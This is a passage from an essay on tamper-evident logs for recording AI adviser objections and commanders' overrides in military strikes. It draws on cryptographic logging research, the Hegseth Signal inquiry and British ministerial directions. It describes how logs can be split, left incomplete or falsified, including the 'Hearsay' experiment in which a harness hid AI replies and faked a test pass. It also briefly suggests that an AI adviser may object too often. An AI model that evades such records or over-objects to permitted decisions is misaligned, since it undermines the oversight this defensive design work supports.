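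A log's keeper can also maintain two versions of it. The inspector general sees the version that includes the warehouse override, and a parliamentary committee sees the version that omits it. Each version passes every internal check. Laurie and colleagues concede that Certificate Transparency alone doesn't prevent this, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted party.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested several of these attacks at ten places in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits, missing the one to the last entry because no entry followed it, and detected none of the split logs. The chain and tree together detected all ten edits, but detecting the split logs required a root published outside the system.

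### Destroying old keys

One defence is to prevent the machine that writes the log from forging its earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) considered this problem in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Their design has an untrusted computer, which an attacker may eventually seize, and a trusted computer that it can only sometimes reach. The two share a secret key before the log begins. For each entry, the untrusted computer uses the key to calculate an authentication code, which nobody can produce without that key. It then hashes the key to get the next key and erases the old one.

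Hashing can't be reversed, so someone who seizes the computer after entry 500 finds key 501 but can't work out key 500. The attacker can write false entries from then on or wipe the disk, but can't alter the first 500 entries without detection. The trusted computer still has the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check every code. The log also ends with a closing entry, and an attacker who cuts the log short can't forge a closing entry at the earlier point.

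With these codes, unlike ordinary signatures, anyone who has the first key can forge the entire log. If the headquarters' own technicians keep that key, the method protects the log from the enemy but not from the headquarters. An inspector general's office would be a better place to keep it.

Schneier and Kelsey assumed that the logging computer is honest until someone captures it, while Crosby and Wallach assumed that it may be dishonest from the start. The second assumption is safer when the keeper's superiors may want an entry to disappear. Crosby and Wallach rely on auditors, who must keep collecting the log's published roots and demanding proofs that the roots agree with one another. They point out that if the keeper knows nobody will check an entry, the log isn't tamper-evident.

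### Lodging fingerprints with witnesses

A witness is an outside body that receives and stores the log's fingerprints. In Mih's design, the keeper regularly signs a checkpoint, which holds the number of entries and one commitment to the whole history, much like a root. The keeper sends this to the witness with a consistency proof, and the witness checks that the new checkpoint extends the last one it accepted. If the check fails, as it will when the keeper has rewritten or shortened the log, the witness must refuse the checkpoint and treat the failure as evidence of tampering.

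The keeper must also announce the longest interval between checkpoints, so that others can notice when one is missing and ask about it. Entries newer than the last witnessed checkpoint have no more protection than entries in an ordinary log. A checkpoint seen only by a witness that the keeper runs does not count as witnessed.

One witness could still collude with the keeper, so logs usually have several witnesses and require a minimum number of signatures. *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification, uses such a quorum to prevent split logs. Suppose there are five witnesses and every checkpoint needs three signatures. Any two groups of three drawn from five share at least one member, so the keeper can't get two conflicting versions approved unless at least one witness signs both. If every checkpoint needs four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest. The five could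 include an inspector general, a legislative committee's staff, a court and an allied defence ministry.

Witnesses also help to establish when someone wrote an entry. Computer clocks are easy to change, so a commander could write a justification after a bad strike and date it an hour earlier. But if a witness received at 14:05 a checkpoint covering the justification, and the bomb fell at 14:10, the commander wrote the justification before the bomb fell. An entry can be backdated by at most the checkpoint interval plus any delay in reaching the witness. To prove that an entry is no older than it appears, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta suggest including something in it that nobody could have predicted. A random number that the witness publishes each morning would work.

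Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain as the witness. They estimate the cost at $2.30 for 100,000 entries, with a new root every 100 entries. With a blockchain, two organisations in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a conventional log or time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the organisations already have an agreed auditor. An armed force with an inspector general is mostly in that position, so a blockchain seems unnecessary.

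Witnesses check the log's structure and leave the content of entries to auditors, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, a paper on a system for recording what AI agents do, warns that anyone with the signing key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. An objection that was never logged leaves no trace, a limit that *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) states as a formal result.

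### Receipts and running costs

A crash can also remove a record accidentally. When a program saves a file, the data often stay briefly in temporary memory before they reach the disk. If the power fails during that time, the strike may go ahead with no objection on file. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) deals with this by having the log return a signed receipt that states whether the record has reached the disk. Whoever holds the receipt can later demand the matching entry, which also makes it harder for the log's keeper to deny that the entry existed.

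Waiting for the disk took about 16 milliseconds in Beshane's main test, over a hundred times longer than not waiting. This delay is a serious problem for a system that answers thousands of requests a second, but a commander approving a strike would never notice it. The table compares the measured overhead of several designs.

| Source | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crosby and Wallach | Tree-based log on one processor core, with signatures | 1,750 entries a second |
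| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Chain, tree and outside anchoring, synthetic data | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry |
| Beshane | Signed receipt without waiting for the disk | 0.14 milliseconds, 27,193 requests a second |
| Beshane | Signed receipt after the disk confirms | 16 milliseconds, about 240 requests a second |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | 314 machines sending records to one service | At most 61.6 requests a second, none lost |

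Most of these systems are prototypes tested on a single computer. In the one large test, one request in a hundred to Seyedkazemi Ardebili's service took more than 26.8 seconds under heavy load. Still, Beshane's slower setting could handle more than 800 times the 1,000 targeting decisions an hour that the US Army hopes to make. At 512 bytes each, a day of decisions at the Army's rate would take up about 12 megabytes. Screenshots at two megabytes each would take up perhaps 48 gigabytes a day, which is still cheap to store.

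Armed forces would have to decide what happens when the log fails. Beshane's software stops if it can't write a record, while Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder drops entries rather than delay the system it observes. Neither rule suits every strike. A planned attack on a warehouse can wait ten minutes while a technician restarts a server, and it should, because otherwise a commander could use a fault to avoid a record. A unit under fire can't wait, so it should be able to proceed with a paper note of the objection and add an entry to the log once it works again.

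### Units that lose contact

Witnesses are hardest to reach where armies most often fight, because an enemy will jam radios and cut cables. A unit without a network can keep chaining entries, but no one outside the unit will know the current state of its log. The computing demands are small. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a Merkle tree system for small devices that handles more than 130,000 entries a second in under five megabytes of memory.

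Schneier and Kelsey suggested low-technology ways to communicate. A courier can carry the messages that set up a log on a disk, or someone can read a short code over a voice line. They thought a 22-digit code would be enough, with 20 of the digits coming from a shortened hash. A signaller could lodge a checkpoint in the same way, but 20 digits is too short if the log's keeper is under suspicion. Matching the hash of an existing record would take around 10²⁰ attempts. But a keeper who prepares many variants of an honest and a dishonest record together needs only one from each set to match. That would take roughly 10¹⁰ attempts, which is easy for a modern computer. A full SHA-256 hash has up to 78 digits and takes about a minute to read out.

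Units can also help verify each other's logs. In another of Schneier and Kelsey's schemes, when two machines make contact, each records the other's latest chain value in its own log. If a battalion's log disappears or changes, its neighbour's log still contains the chain value from their last contact. A colonel who wanted to alter Tuesday's entries undetected would need help from every unit the battalion had contacted since.

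Erasing keys protects the log's secrecy as well as its integrity. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine derives a separate encryption key for each entry from that entry's authentication key, and erases both after use. An enemy who overruns a command post therefore can't read the earlier objections, which might reveal what its opponent knew and didn't know. The unit can't read its own old entries either, unless the trusted computer sends back the keys. Staff who keep an unencrypted copy for convenience give up this protection.

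Cryptography cannot prevent a record from being destroyed. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion takes hardware that can't erase what it has written, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. It also helps to send a copy to a second site whenever the unit has a connection. Missing checkpoints are harder to interpret in war than in an office, because a six-hour gap may be due to tampering or jamming. The unit should therefore log when it lost and regained contact, so that inspectors can compare those times with the records of the signals staff and of other units nearby.

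### Keeping the content secret

A record's fingerprint can leave a classified network even if the record can't. An outside body can store the 32-byte fingerprint without learning what the record says, and years later someone with the right clearance can check that the record still matches. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends this arrangement for companies' AI systems, and courts and arms-control experts have looked at similar ideas for state secrets. *AUDIT* (2018) applies cryptography to sealed American surveillance orders, so that the public can hold the process to account without learning who the targets are. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that a state such as North Korea commit to a complete list of its military sites at the start of negotiations and reveal it in stages. Inspectors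 could verify each stage against the original commitment, so the state couldn't quietly revise the list. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests cryptographically protected declarations for missile silos.

An override log could work like the North Korean list. The armed force would commit to all its records as it made them, then open individual ones to inspectors as cases came up. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each entry its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. Their scheme derives the keys in each batch from a master key, so anyone who obtains that master key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

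The fingerprints can reveal some information about the entries. If an entry says only "proceed" or "cancel", an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches. The inclusion proof for entry 3 includes the hash of entry 4, so someone could do this during an ordinary inspection. The usual fix is to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Checkpoints also show how many entries the log has, and an enemy could infer from a sudden jump from 200 a day to 2,000 that an offensive is coming. Mih allows keepers to pad the log with dummy entries, and an armed force could add enough of them to keep the daily total constant.

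The armed force also has to preserve the secret record, because without it the fingerprint shows only that something once existed. The hash function may also become unsafe while the record is still secret. Schneier and Kelsey gave SHA-1 as an example of a suitable hash function in 1998, but it was no longer safe by 2017, when researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable Safeguards Records*, addresses the same problem for nuclear waste, whose records must outlast any signature method now in use, and sets out a procedure for moving them to new methods without breaking the chain. The keeper of an override log would have to hash all the old records again with a stronger function and lodge the new root with the witnesses before anyone could forge the old one.

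## Why an untampered log can still be incomplete

If outside witnesses hold a hash chain's fingerprints, the chain can show that nobody has changed an entry since it was logged. Cryptographers call this property integrity. It doesn't guarantee completeness, which means that the log contains everything it should. If an AI adviser objects to a warehouse strike and the software never records the objection, that day's log will still pass every cryptographic check.

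Company auditors have long checked separately that the sales in the books took place and that the books include every sale. For the second check they have to start outside the books, for example by asking customers what they bought.

### Why checking the log can't reveal the gap

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves the point within a simple model. Applied to an override log, the argument runs as follows:

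1. The armed force's own staff and software write the log, and they may sign it.
2. They can leave out an event.
3. Hashes, signatures and checkpoints cover only the entries that exist, so an event that nobody logged leaves them all valid.
4. Two different days can therefore produce identical logs. On one day the adviser had no objection to the warehouse strike. On the other it objected, and the software dropped the objection.
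5. An inspector who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both days. "Complete" would be wrong about the day with the dropped objection, and "incomplete" would be wrong about the other.

An untampered log can't settle whether an objection or override went unrecorded, so any yes-or-no answer based on the log alone could be wrong. Adding witnesses doesn't help, because they would receive the same root hash whether the event went unrecorded or never happened.

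The proof no longer applies once the inspector can read another record that the log's keeper doesn't control and that would differ between the two days. Even then, proving a log incomplete is much easier than proving it complete, since finding one strike without an entry is enough, whereas no number of tidy entries can establish that every strike has one.

The hash chain still has some value here, because it stops the keeper from secretly adding the missing objection afterward. If a copy turns up a year later, the inspector can show that the objection wasn't in the log on the day of the strike.

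### The 28 false logs

The same paper cites *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on harnesses, the programs that run AI agents. A harness passes messages to and from the model, carries out the commands the model requests, and usually writes the only log of what happened. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of a coding assistant called aider, then made the harness write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check, because the harness had falsified each one before hashing it.

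The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness. One part copied every message between the harness and the model, and another recorded which programs ran and which files changed. They then compared the ledger with the log, treating events found only in the ledger as omissions and those found only in the log as inventions. The comparison caught all 28 falsehoods.

That was an easy test, since the researchers knew what they had falsified. They then ran a harder one, fixing their rules in advance and using 84 new sessions with another company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted changes and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. All the tasks were short coding jobs, so the rates may not hold in a headquarters, but the hash chain would fail there too because its failure follows from how it works.

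The ledger also exposed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one command per reply from the model. When the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks again, but it logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its logs lacked commands the model had issued, for this or a similar reason. A military system could easily have the same fault. If the adviser must object by filling in a form, and the software discards any form with a blank field, an objection could disappear without anyone intending it.

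Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log is incomplete. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether aider's logs were faithful accounts of the runs. One model flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also flagged 5 of 13 faithful logs. The other did worse, flagging 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

In a more deceptive version of the experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the log and the copied messages contained the same false information. Only the part of the ledger that monitored the programs themselves had the real result, and it exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The military equivalent would be staff software that gives the adviser a false date for the warehouse image. The adviser would have no reason to object, and an inspector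 would have to get the true date from the imagery archive.

### No order without a receipt

One remedy is to block any strike that has not been logged. When the commander approves a strike, the log stores the advice and the decision and returns a signed receipt, as Beshane's software does. The system that transmits orders sends the order only after checking the receipt. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a similar rule for companies' AI agents, under which an action proceeds only if every relevant control has confirmed it. Tallam argues for the design's guarantees but does not formally prove them.

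The receipt has to name the strike and the version of the plan. Otherwise, a staff officer could use an earlier strike's receipt to release a bomb. If nobody consulted the adviser, the log should still issue a receipt, for an entry recording that nobody did.

The rule covers only orders that pass through the transmitting system, and a commander can bypass that system by giving an order over the radio in five seconds. Units under fire also need an exception, which others may be tempted to use. A receipt also doesn't show that the entry is accurate, so Aider's false logs could have had valid receipts too.

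### Numbering

Numbered entries make some gaps visible, which is why businesses use numbered receipts. But if the log assigns the numbers itself, they add little to a hash chain, because an event that never reached the log never received a number. It's better for another system to assign the number earlier. The targeting database could number each nomination when an analyst creates it, and the advice log would then need an entry for every number, even if the entry is only "withdrawn before review". If the log contains 206 and 208 but not 207, the inspector can ask for the record of nomination 207.

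The inspector also needs to know the last number issued, because entries missing from the end leave no gap in the numbering. Units that expect to lose contact could take a block of numbers with them and account for the unused ones later. Some gaps will have ordinary causes, such as a crash or a duplicate nomination, and explaining them will take someone's time.

Numbering target nominations can't reveal a strike that bypassed the database. If a pilot spots a truck and a commander approves the attack by radio, the database may have no nomination for that strike.

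### 412 releases and 405 records

Reconciliation starts from the other end, with the bombs. An air force counts them for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, such as ordering more. Imagine that over a month an inspector finds 412 weapon releases in the aircraft and munitions records but only 405 records of advice. Each advice record matches one release, which leaves seven to explain. The inspector might find the following:

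| Releases | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Aircraft dropped a second bomb on a target that already had an advice record | Explained |
| 1 | A pilot in trouble jettisoned a bomb at sea | Explained |
| 2 | Crews supported troops under fire, and staff never entered the paper notes | Late entries needed |
| 1 | A commander gave the order by telephone, with no trace of any advice | Unexplained |

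The last bomb release, which is unexplained, is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove misconduct. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a similar, smaller case, in which a mail server shows four emails from an AI agent's account and the agent's log shows three. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The question stays open until another record identifies the sender. In the bomb's case, the adviser's own server might show whether anyone asked for advice that hour.

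Subtracting the number of advice records from the number of weapon releases can understate how many records are missing. With 412 releases and 405 advice records, the difference is 7. But if 12 of those records concern strikes that commanders later cancelled, only 393 match a release, and 19 releases have no record. The inspector therefore has to match individual strikes, which is practical only if the aircraft's records and the advice log identify each strike by the same number.

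A perfect match would show that every release has an advice record, but not that the record contains the objection. Finding a missing objection requires a recorder between the model and the commander's screen, like the ledger in the *Hearsay* experiment. That ledger took up 2.78 times as much storage as the logs it was used to check, which is a modest amount for text.

The recorders also have to be independent of each other, because if one headquarters keeps both sets of records, its staff can remove a strike from both. Dai and colleagues addressed a similar problem by retrieving the model company's copies of 708 messages, which matched their ledger exactly. A model on a classified network might leave no copy with the company that made it, so an armed force would need someone else to keep the second copy, perhaps the inspector general.

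Rules for matching records also need testing before use. In an earlier test by Dai and colleagues, their preset rules flagged 37 of 115 honest logs, mostly because of one harmless quirk in how the harnesses finish a run. Adding exceptions for such quirks cut the number of flagged logs to one. Until those exceptions are in place, an inspector who investigated every mismatch would waste a lot of time on honest logs.

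### Calls and earlier decisions

Reconciliation works only on events that left a record somewhere, and much of a decision can happen outside the log. Senior American officials discussed the 15 March 2025 strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, had added the editor of The Atlantic by mistake, and the magazine published the conversation. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, investigated Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's part in the chat in a report dated 2 December 2025.

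According to the watchdog's chronology, Hegseth had a call with the head of CENTCOM at 11:35 that morning. At 11:44 he wrote in the chat that he had just confirmed with CENTCOM that the mission was a go, so the confirmation presumably came by voice. A telephone log could record that the two men spoke, but not whether either raised a doubt. PBS's *Read the full report on Hegseth's use of Signal* mentions the controversy over the September 2025 boat strike, in which Hegseth reportedly gave forces a verbal order to "kill everybody".

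The chat also shows how early people can make the main decision. Before the strikes, Vice President JD Vance wrote that there was a strong argument for waiting a month, but that he would support the group's consensus. Hegseth replied that waiting would not fundamentally change anything, and another participant recalled that the president had already given a "green light". An AI adviser that received the target list after this exchange could still have objected to a particular building. But its log would have shown advice followed by a decision, even though the president had already decided to attack. Timestamps record when a commander pressed a button, which may be hours after the commander decided, even if nobody was deliberately avoiding the adviser.

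### The Signal messages

Federal law lets officials use a private messaging account for government business only if they copy each message to an official account when they send it or forward a complete copy within 20 days. When the watchdog asked for Hegseth's messages, the Pentagon provided screenshots taken from his phone on 27 March. The chat was first set to delete messages after one week, and Waltz extended this to four weeks shortly before the first strike results arrived. The screenshots therefore include the congratulations after the strikes but not Vance's argument for delay or Hegseth's list of launch times.

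The watchdog concluded that Hegseth and his office had broken the law and the Pentagon's own policy on keeping records. The watchdog had to rely on The Atlantic's transcript for the full conversation. Hegseth declined an interview, and his office refused access to the phone. The Pentagon held a fuller version compiled by the White House, but declined to hand it over because the Pentagon had not created it. A Pentagon lawyer blamed Hegseth's busy schedule for the failure to keep the messages and questioned The Atlantic's accuracy, but supplied no documents to support either claim.

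The Pentagon inspector general's report found against Hegseth on record-keeping, though it accepted that he had the authority to declassify the details he shared. *Pentagon Inspector General Report Not 'Total Exoneration' for Hegseth* (FactCheck.org, 2025) rejects his claim that the report was a "total exoneration".

The official channel worked throughout. CENTCOM's commander sent four emails about the operation over a classified network, and the watchdog obtained all four. It compared the first email with The Atlantic's transcript of the Signal chat and found that Hegseth's message repeated much of the email. A hash chain over those emails would have passed verification, but the emails would still have lacked the argument about whether to strike. An independent record of that argument existed only because Waltz had added the wrong person to the chat.

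The problem was wider than one chat. A companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), reviewed seven of the office's earlier reports, which had repeatedly found staff using unapproved apps and failing to keep records. Of the 48 recommendations in those reports, 22 were still open in September 2025. Some staff thought the apps looked secure, and staff at a supply hub in Romania lacked the equipment to work through approved systems. But in one Pentagon technology office, four of the director's 11 subordinates described a perception that people used an app to avoid laws on public access and record-keeping. The inspector general recommended better official software, which would help the staff in Romania but probably not change the behaviour of anyone trying to avoid a record.

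Courts offer little help once messages are deleted. In June 2025, a judge found that the watchdog group American Oversight had not shown that the court could do anything about Signal messages that were already deleted, according to OPB's *Federal judge declines to order Trump officials to recover deleted Signal messages* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat* (2026) reports that the group and the officials it had sued agreed to end the case in the spring of 2026.

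In June 2026, another lawsuit revealed records of 13 more Signal groups from the first half of 2025. Mediaite's *Pete Hegseth and Marco Rubio Stayed on Signal Chats* describes one group, administered by General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, in which messages were set to disappear after eight hours. A doubt raised in such a group on the first day of a 72-hour planning cycle would be gone long before the strike. Caine's spokesperson said that he used Signal for administrative matters and within the rules. Officials had also told a court that they had installed software to preserve Signal messages. Democracy Forward (2026), the group that obtained the records, asked the National Archives to act on what it considered further likely failures to preserve messages.

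An override log can't capture private chats, but it can make them riskier to hide. The form a commander signs could include a question about whether anyone discussed the objection outside the system, and if so, when and with whom. A commander could lie, but a phone record or another participant's screenshot might later contradict the signed answer.

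## Overrides and the written reasons for them

A commander fills in that form only for an override, which is when an authorised human decides to proceed despite a recorded objection. Many decisions would be harder to classify, but the warehouse strike was clearly an override because the commander read the AI adviser's objection about the three-year-old image and ordered the strike anyway.

### Hard cases

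Suppose the adviser objects to the warehouse strike on two grounds: the image is three years old, and the planned bomb is big enough to damage the building next door. The commander switches to a smaller bomb but doesn't get a new image. The staff should submit the new plan to the adviser, which should withdraw its objection about the bomb and keep the one about the image. If the commander then proceeds, the override and its written justification need to cover only the objection about the image.

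The commander may think that the smaller bomb also removes the other ground for the objection, since the blast no longer reaches the neighbouring building. The commander may well be right, but going ahead should still count as an override as long as the adviser maintains the objection. Otherwise commanders could clear any objection by declaring it resolved. A commander who is right need only write a sentence or two explaining why.

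A commander might also approve a strike without reading the warning. If the adviser's ground was on the approval screen, the approval counts as an override, because otherwise commanders could avoid the rule by not reading warnings. If the warning was behind an icon that the commander never clicked, there was no override, but the staff have to explain why the warning didn't reach the commander. The system can prevent most of these cases by holding a planned strike until the justification form is complete and showing the adviser's ground at the top of that form.

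US Army doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but not responsibility. If a colonel hands the warehouse decision to a deputy, the deputy signs the justification, because the deputy makes the decision. The record should also show when the colonel handed it over and whether the colonel had already seen the objection, because leaving the decision to a deputy after reading a serious warning is also a choice. If a general orders the strike despite the objection, the general is overriding it, and the colonel only has to cite the order.

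Self-defence leaves the least time. If rockets are landing on a base and the adviser objects to returning fire, the commander may have five seconds. Firing is still an override, but the commander has to justify it afterwards. Most urgent decisions allow a little more time. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI model at 02:47 and has 90 seconds to authorise it, including 30 for the legal officer's advice. People speak about 25 words in ten seconds, so even this commander could give a one-sentence reason aloud for the system to record. The article also proposes a flag for recommendations based on suspect data, which wouldn't stop the strike but would change what the unit has to document and could trigger a review afterwards.

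British government departments face a similar problem when they must spend money before they can get the Treasury's consent. HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* (2026) allows consent after the fact only if the Treasury would have agreed at the time, and never if the department made too little effort to ask. A justification written after a strike should likewise rely only on what the commander knew when firing, and explain why it couldn't be written earlier. The guidance also suggests that departments appoint "loggists" to record each spending decision in a crisis. A headquarters could give a junior officer a similar job.

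| Case | Override? | Written justification |
|---|---|---|
| Planned strike goes ahead unchanged | Yes | Before the strike |
| New plan meets one of two grounds | Yes, on the other ground | Before, for that ground only |
| New plan meets the whole objection | No | None |
| Ground was on the approval screen but the commander didn't read it | Yes | Before |
| Warning sat behind an icon the commander never opened | No | None, but the staff explain the failed delivery |
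| A deputy makes the decision | Yes, by the deputy | Before, signed by the deputy |
| Urgent strike with 90 seconds to decide | Yes | Spoken reason before, written version after |
| Self-defence with seconds to spare | Yes | Afterwards |
| Commander calls off the strike | No | None |

### What makes a justification checkable

A stranger with the right clearance should be able to check a justification years later. For that, it has to answer the ground the adviser gave and name the evidence the commander relied on. The commander also has to sign it before anyone knows how the strike went. A poor justification for the warehouse strike might read:

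> Military necessity. The intelligence on this target is solid. I have considered the risk to civilians and accept it.

All of this may be true, but it doesn't mention the image or the school. The commander could paste it into the record of any other strike and it would fit just as well. A good justification might read:

> The objection is right that our newest image is three years old. The next satellite pass is at 16:00, and according to intelligence report 114, the rocket parts will leave by noon, so I can't wait for it. A scout on the north ridge reported at 07:20 that there were armed guards at the gate and no children on the road. The scout could not see the building next door. Today is Friday, when schools in this district are closed. I judge that the rockets are the greater danger. I signed this at 08:15 for a strike at 09:30.

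An inspector can check the satellite schedule, report 114, the scout's message and the school week. The commander also admits what the scout couldn't see. The decision may still be wrong, for example because families are sheltering in the school on a day without lessons, but the inspector could then identify the step where the reasoning failed.

The form should also accept "I have no evidence against this objection, and I am taking the risk because...". A commander who must cite evidence but has none may be tempted to make some up.

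The time of the signature matters because people write differently once they know the result. After a bomb has hit a school, a commander might leave out the fact that the scout's view was blocked, or remember weighing a risk that never came to mind. If outside witnesses hold a checkpoint from before the strike, they can confirm that the text already existed. A justification written after a self-defence case can't have this protection, so the form should label it as late.

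### Free text or a menu

The form could instead offer a list of reasons, such as "newer intelligence", "target about to move" and "risk acceptable". A menu takes seconds to complete, and an inspector can count the answers across hundreds of strikes. But a commander who clicks "newer intelligence" doesn't record what the intelligence was. A menu also suggests acceptable reasons that commanders may not have had, and a tired officer may just click the first one.

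Free text avoids these problems but takes longer to write and read. The extra time looks modest for planned strikes. If an AI adviser had objected to one target in twenty in the Iran campaign, commanders would have had to write at most about 17 justifications a day. At three minutes each, that is less than an hour of writing across the whole force. An inspector taking five minutes over each could read the full 38 days' worth, about 650, in 54 hours. These figures would be higher if the adviser objected much more often.

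The best form probably combines a short menu with a free-text box. The commander would choose one of three responses to the AI's reason for objecting: it is wrong, newer evidence resolves it, or it is right but the strike is worth the risk. The commander would then give the evidence and reasoning in the box. In an emergency, the commander could use the menu alone and fill in the box later.

### The British ministerial direction

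The closest working precedent comes from British public spending. Each government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* requires that officer to check significant proposals against four tests:

- **Regularity:** the spending has a legal basis, approval from Parliament and the Treasury, and room in the budget.
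- **Propriety:** it meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's expectations.
- **Value for money:** it is good value for the public purse as a whole, compared with the alternatives and with doing nothing.
- **Feasibility:** the department can carry it out properly and on time with the resources it has.

If a proposal fails a test, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The accounting officer tells the minister about the conflict and considers whether a change to the proposal would fix it.
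2. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the accounting officer asks for a formal written direction, naming the test or tests that the proposal fails.
3. The minister gives the direction in writing, or gives it orally and promptly confirms it in writing.
4. The accounting officer carries it out "without further ado".
5. The accounting officer promptly sends the papers to the government's chief auditor, a Treasury official and two committees of Parliament, including the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending.
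6. The department publishes the request and the direction, unless the public interest requires secrecy.

Secrecy delays only publication. The auditor and the committees still get the papers, along with an estimate of when they can be published. This arrangement would suit override records, because nearly all of them would be secret when commanders write them.

The direction gives the minister the decision, but according to HM Treasury, the accounting officer's judgement of the proposal stands, and the officer must still try to bring the spending into line with the tests later. A direction also can't make unlawful spending lawful. It has to be specific, so a minister can't use one to waive the tests in general. An override should be specific too, which would stop a commander from telling the staff to ignore all objections about old images for a week. However, the Treasury has let one direction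 cover several areas of spending if the department sets out the case for each separately. A commander could similarly write one justification for ten bunkers on the same base, provided it deals with each bunker.

#### How often ministers use it

Ministers issued 104 directions between 1990 and April 2024, an average of about three a year, but the rate varied widely. The government's collection, *Ministerial Directions*, lists none from 2011 to 2014. The Institute for Government (2021), a London think tank, counted 19 in 2020 alone, against an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. *Directions overview*, a guide to the civil service, puts the 2020 figure at 20 and says that no other year from 1990 to 2022 had more than nine. The pandemic explains most of the jump, since ministers were spending quickly on untried schemes.

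Value for money is by far the most common ground for a direction. The feasibility test dates from 2011, but officials first used it in 2018. The Ministry of Defence has been one of the heaviest users of directions, with 14 of the 55 in an early count by the Institute for Government. The sums range from £500 for travel at the Ministry of Defence to tens of billions of pounds in the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

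These totals may be too low. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024. The Treasury minister replied in March that the government doesn't publish information on them (Murray, 2026, *Ministerial Powers*). The public therefore can't tell whether the list is complete, although the auditor and the committees should be able to.

#### What followed

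Once a minister issues a direction, the spending goes ahead despite the official's written objection, and some of it has gone badly. Prospect's *No minister* lists directions for the Pergau Dam, an aid project in Malaysia, and for two "notoriously wasteful" projects, the charity Kids Company and London's Garden Bridge, which was never built. The Pergau affair led the government to replace a vague requirement that spending be "prudent and economical" with the stricter value-for-money test. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* reports that the surge in 2020 coincided with many policy U-turns, but that doesn't show that the officials' objections were correct.

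Cases in which a minister backed down are harder to see because nobody publishes figures on them. According to the Institute for Government, ministers who hear such a warning normally choose another option, and some former civil servants say that just the threat of asking for a direction can make people think more carefully. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found in 2016 that accounting officers had not asked for directions in several cases with serious value-for-money risks, including FiReControl, a failed reorganisation of emergency services. Some feared that a request would look like a breakdown in their relationship with the minister. An AI adviser has no such relationship to protect, so it is more likely to object too often than too rarely.

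Civil Service World describes a direction as protection for the permanent secretary who asks for one and later has to face a parliamentary committee, because the minister becomes accountable for the choice. An override wouldn't shift responsibility this way, since the commander already had it.

#### Two sets of reasons

Ministers' written reasons vary a lot in quality. As housing secretary, Michael Gove wanted to spend £27 million on fire alarms so that residents of unsafe buildings could stop paying for round-the-clock fire patrols. His accounting officer warned that the spending failed the value-for-money test. According to Inside Housing's *Gove wins battle for extra £27m for fire alarms*, Gove replied that the patrols were doing residents urgent harm and that the alarms were the "quickest and most effective" remedy. His reply at least answers the objection, because value for money depends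 on how a proposal compares with the alternatives. An auditor could check whether a quicker or cheaper remedy existed.

The direction on the departure of Sir Chris Wormald, the head of the civil service, is much weaker. His settlement was £260,000 (McShane, *'Value for money' row erupts over £260,000 payout to former Cabinet Secretary*). The accounting officer, Catherine Little, asked for a direction on propriety and value-for-money grounds, but added that the prime minister could consider the public interest in concluding the matter and in avoiding distraction from the work of government (*Letter from Cat Little*). Starmer repeated those two considerations in his reply (2026, *Letter from the Prime Minister to Cat Little*), so in effect Little had supplied the reasons for overruling her. He wrote that he was satisfied the public interest was met and directed her to proceed, but he didn't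 address whether the payment was good value and cited no evidence.

The Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Secretary ministerial direction* (2026) made both letters public on the day they were written, so anyone could see how thin these reasons were. The Treasury's rules require the accounting officer to name the failed test but set no standard for the minister's answer. An override form should set a standard for the commander's reasons, and the AI adviser shouldn't draft them.

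### Non-concurrence in the US Army

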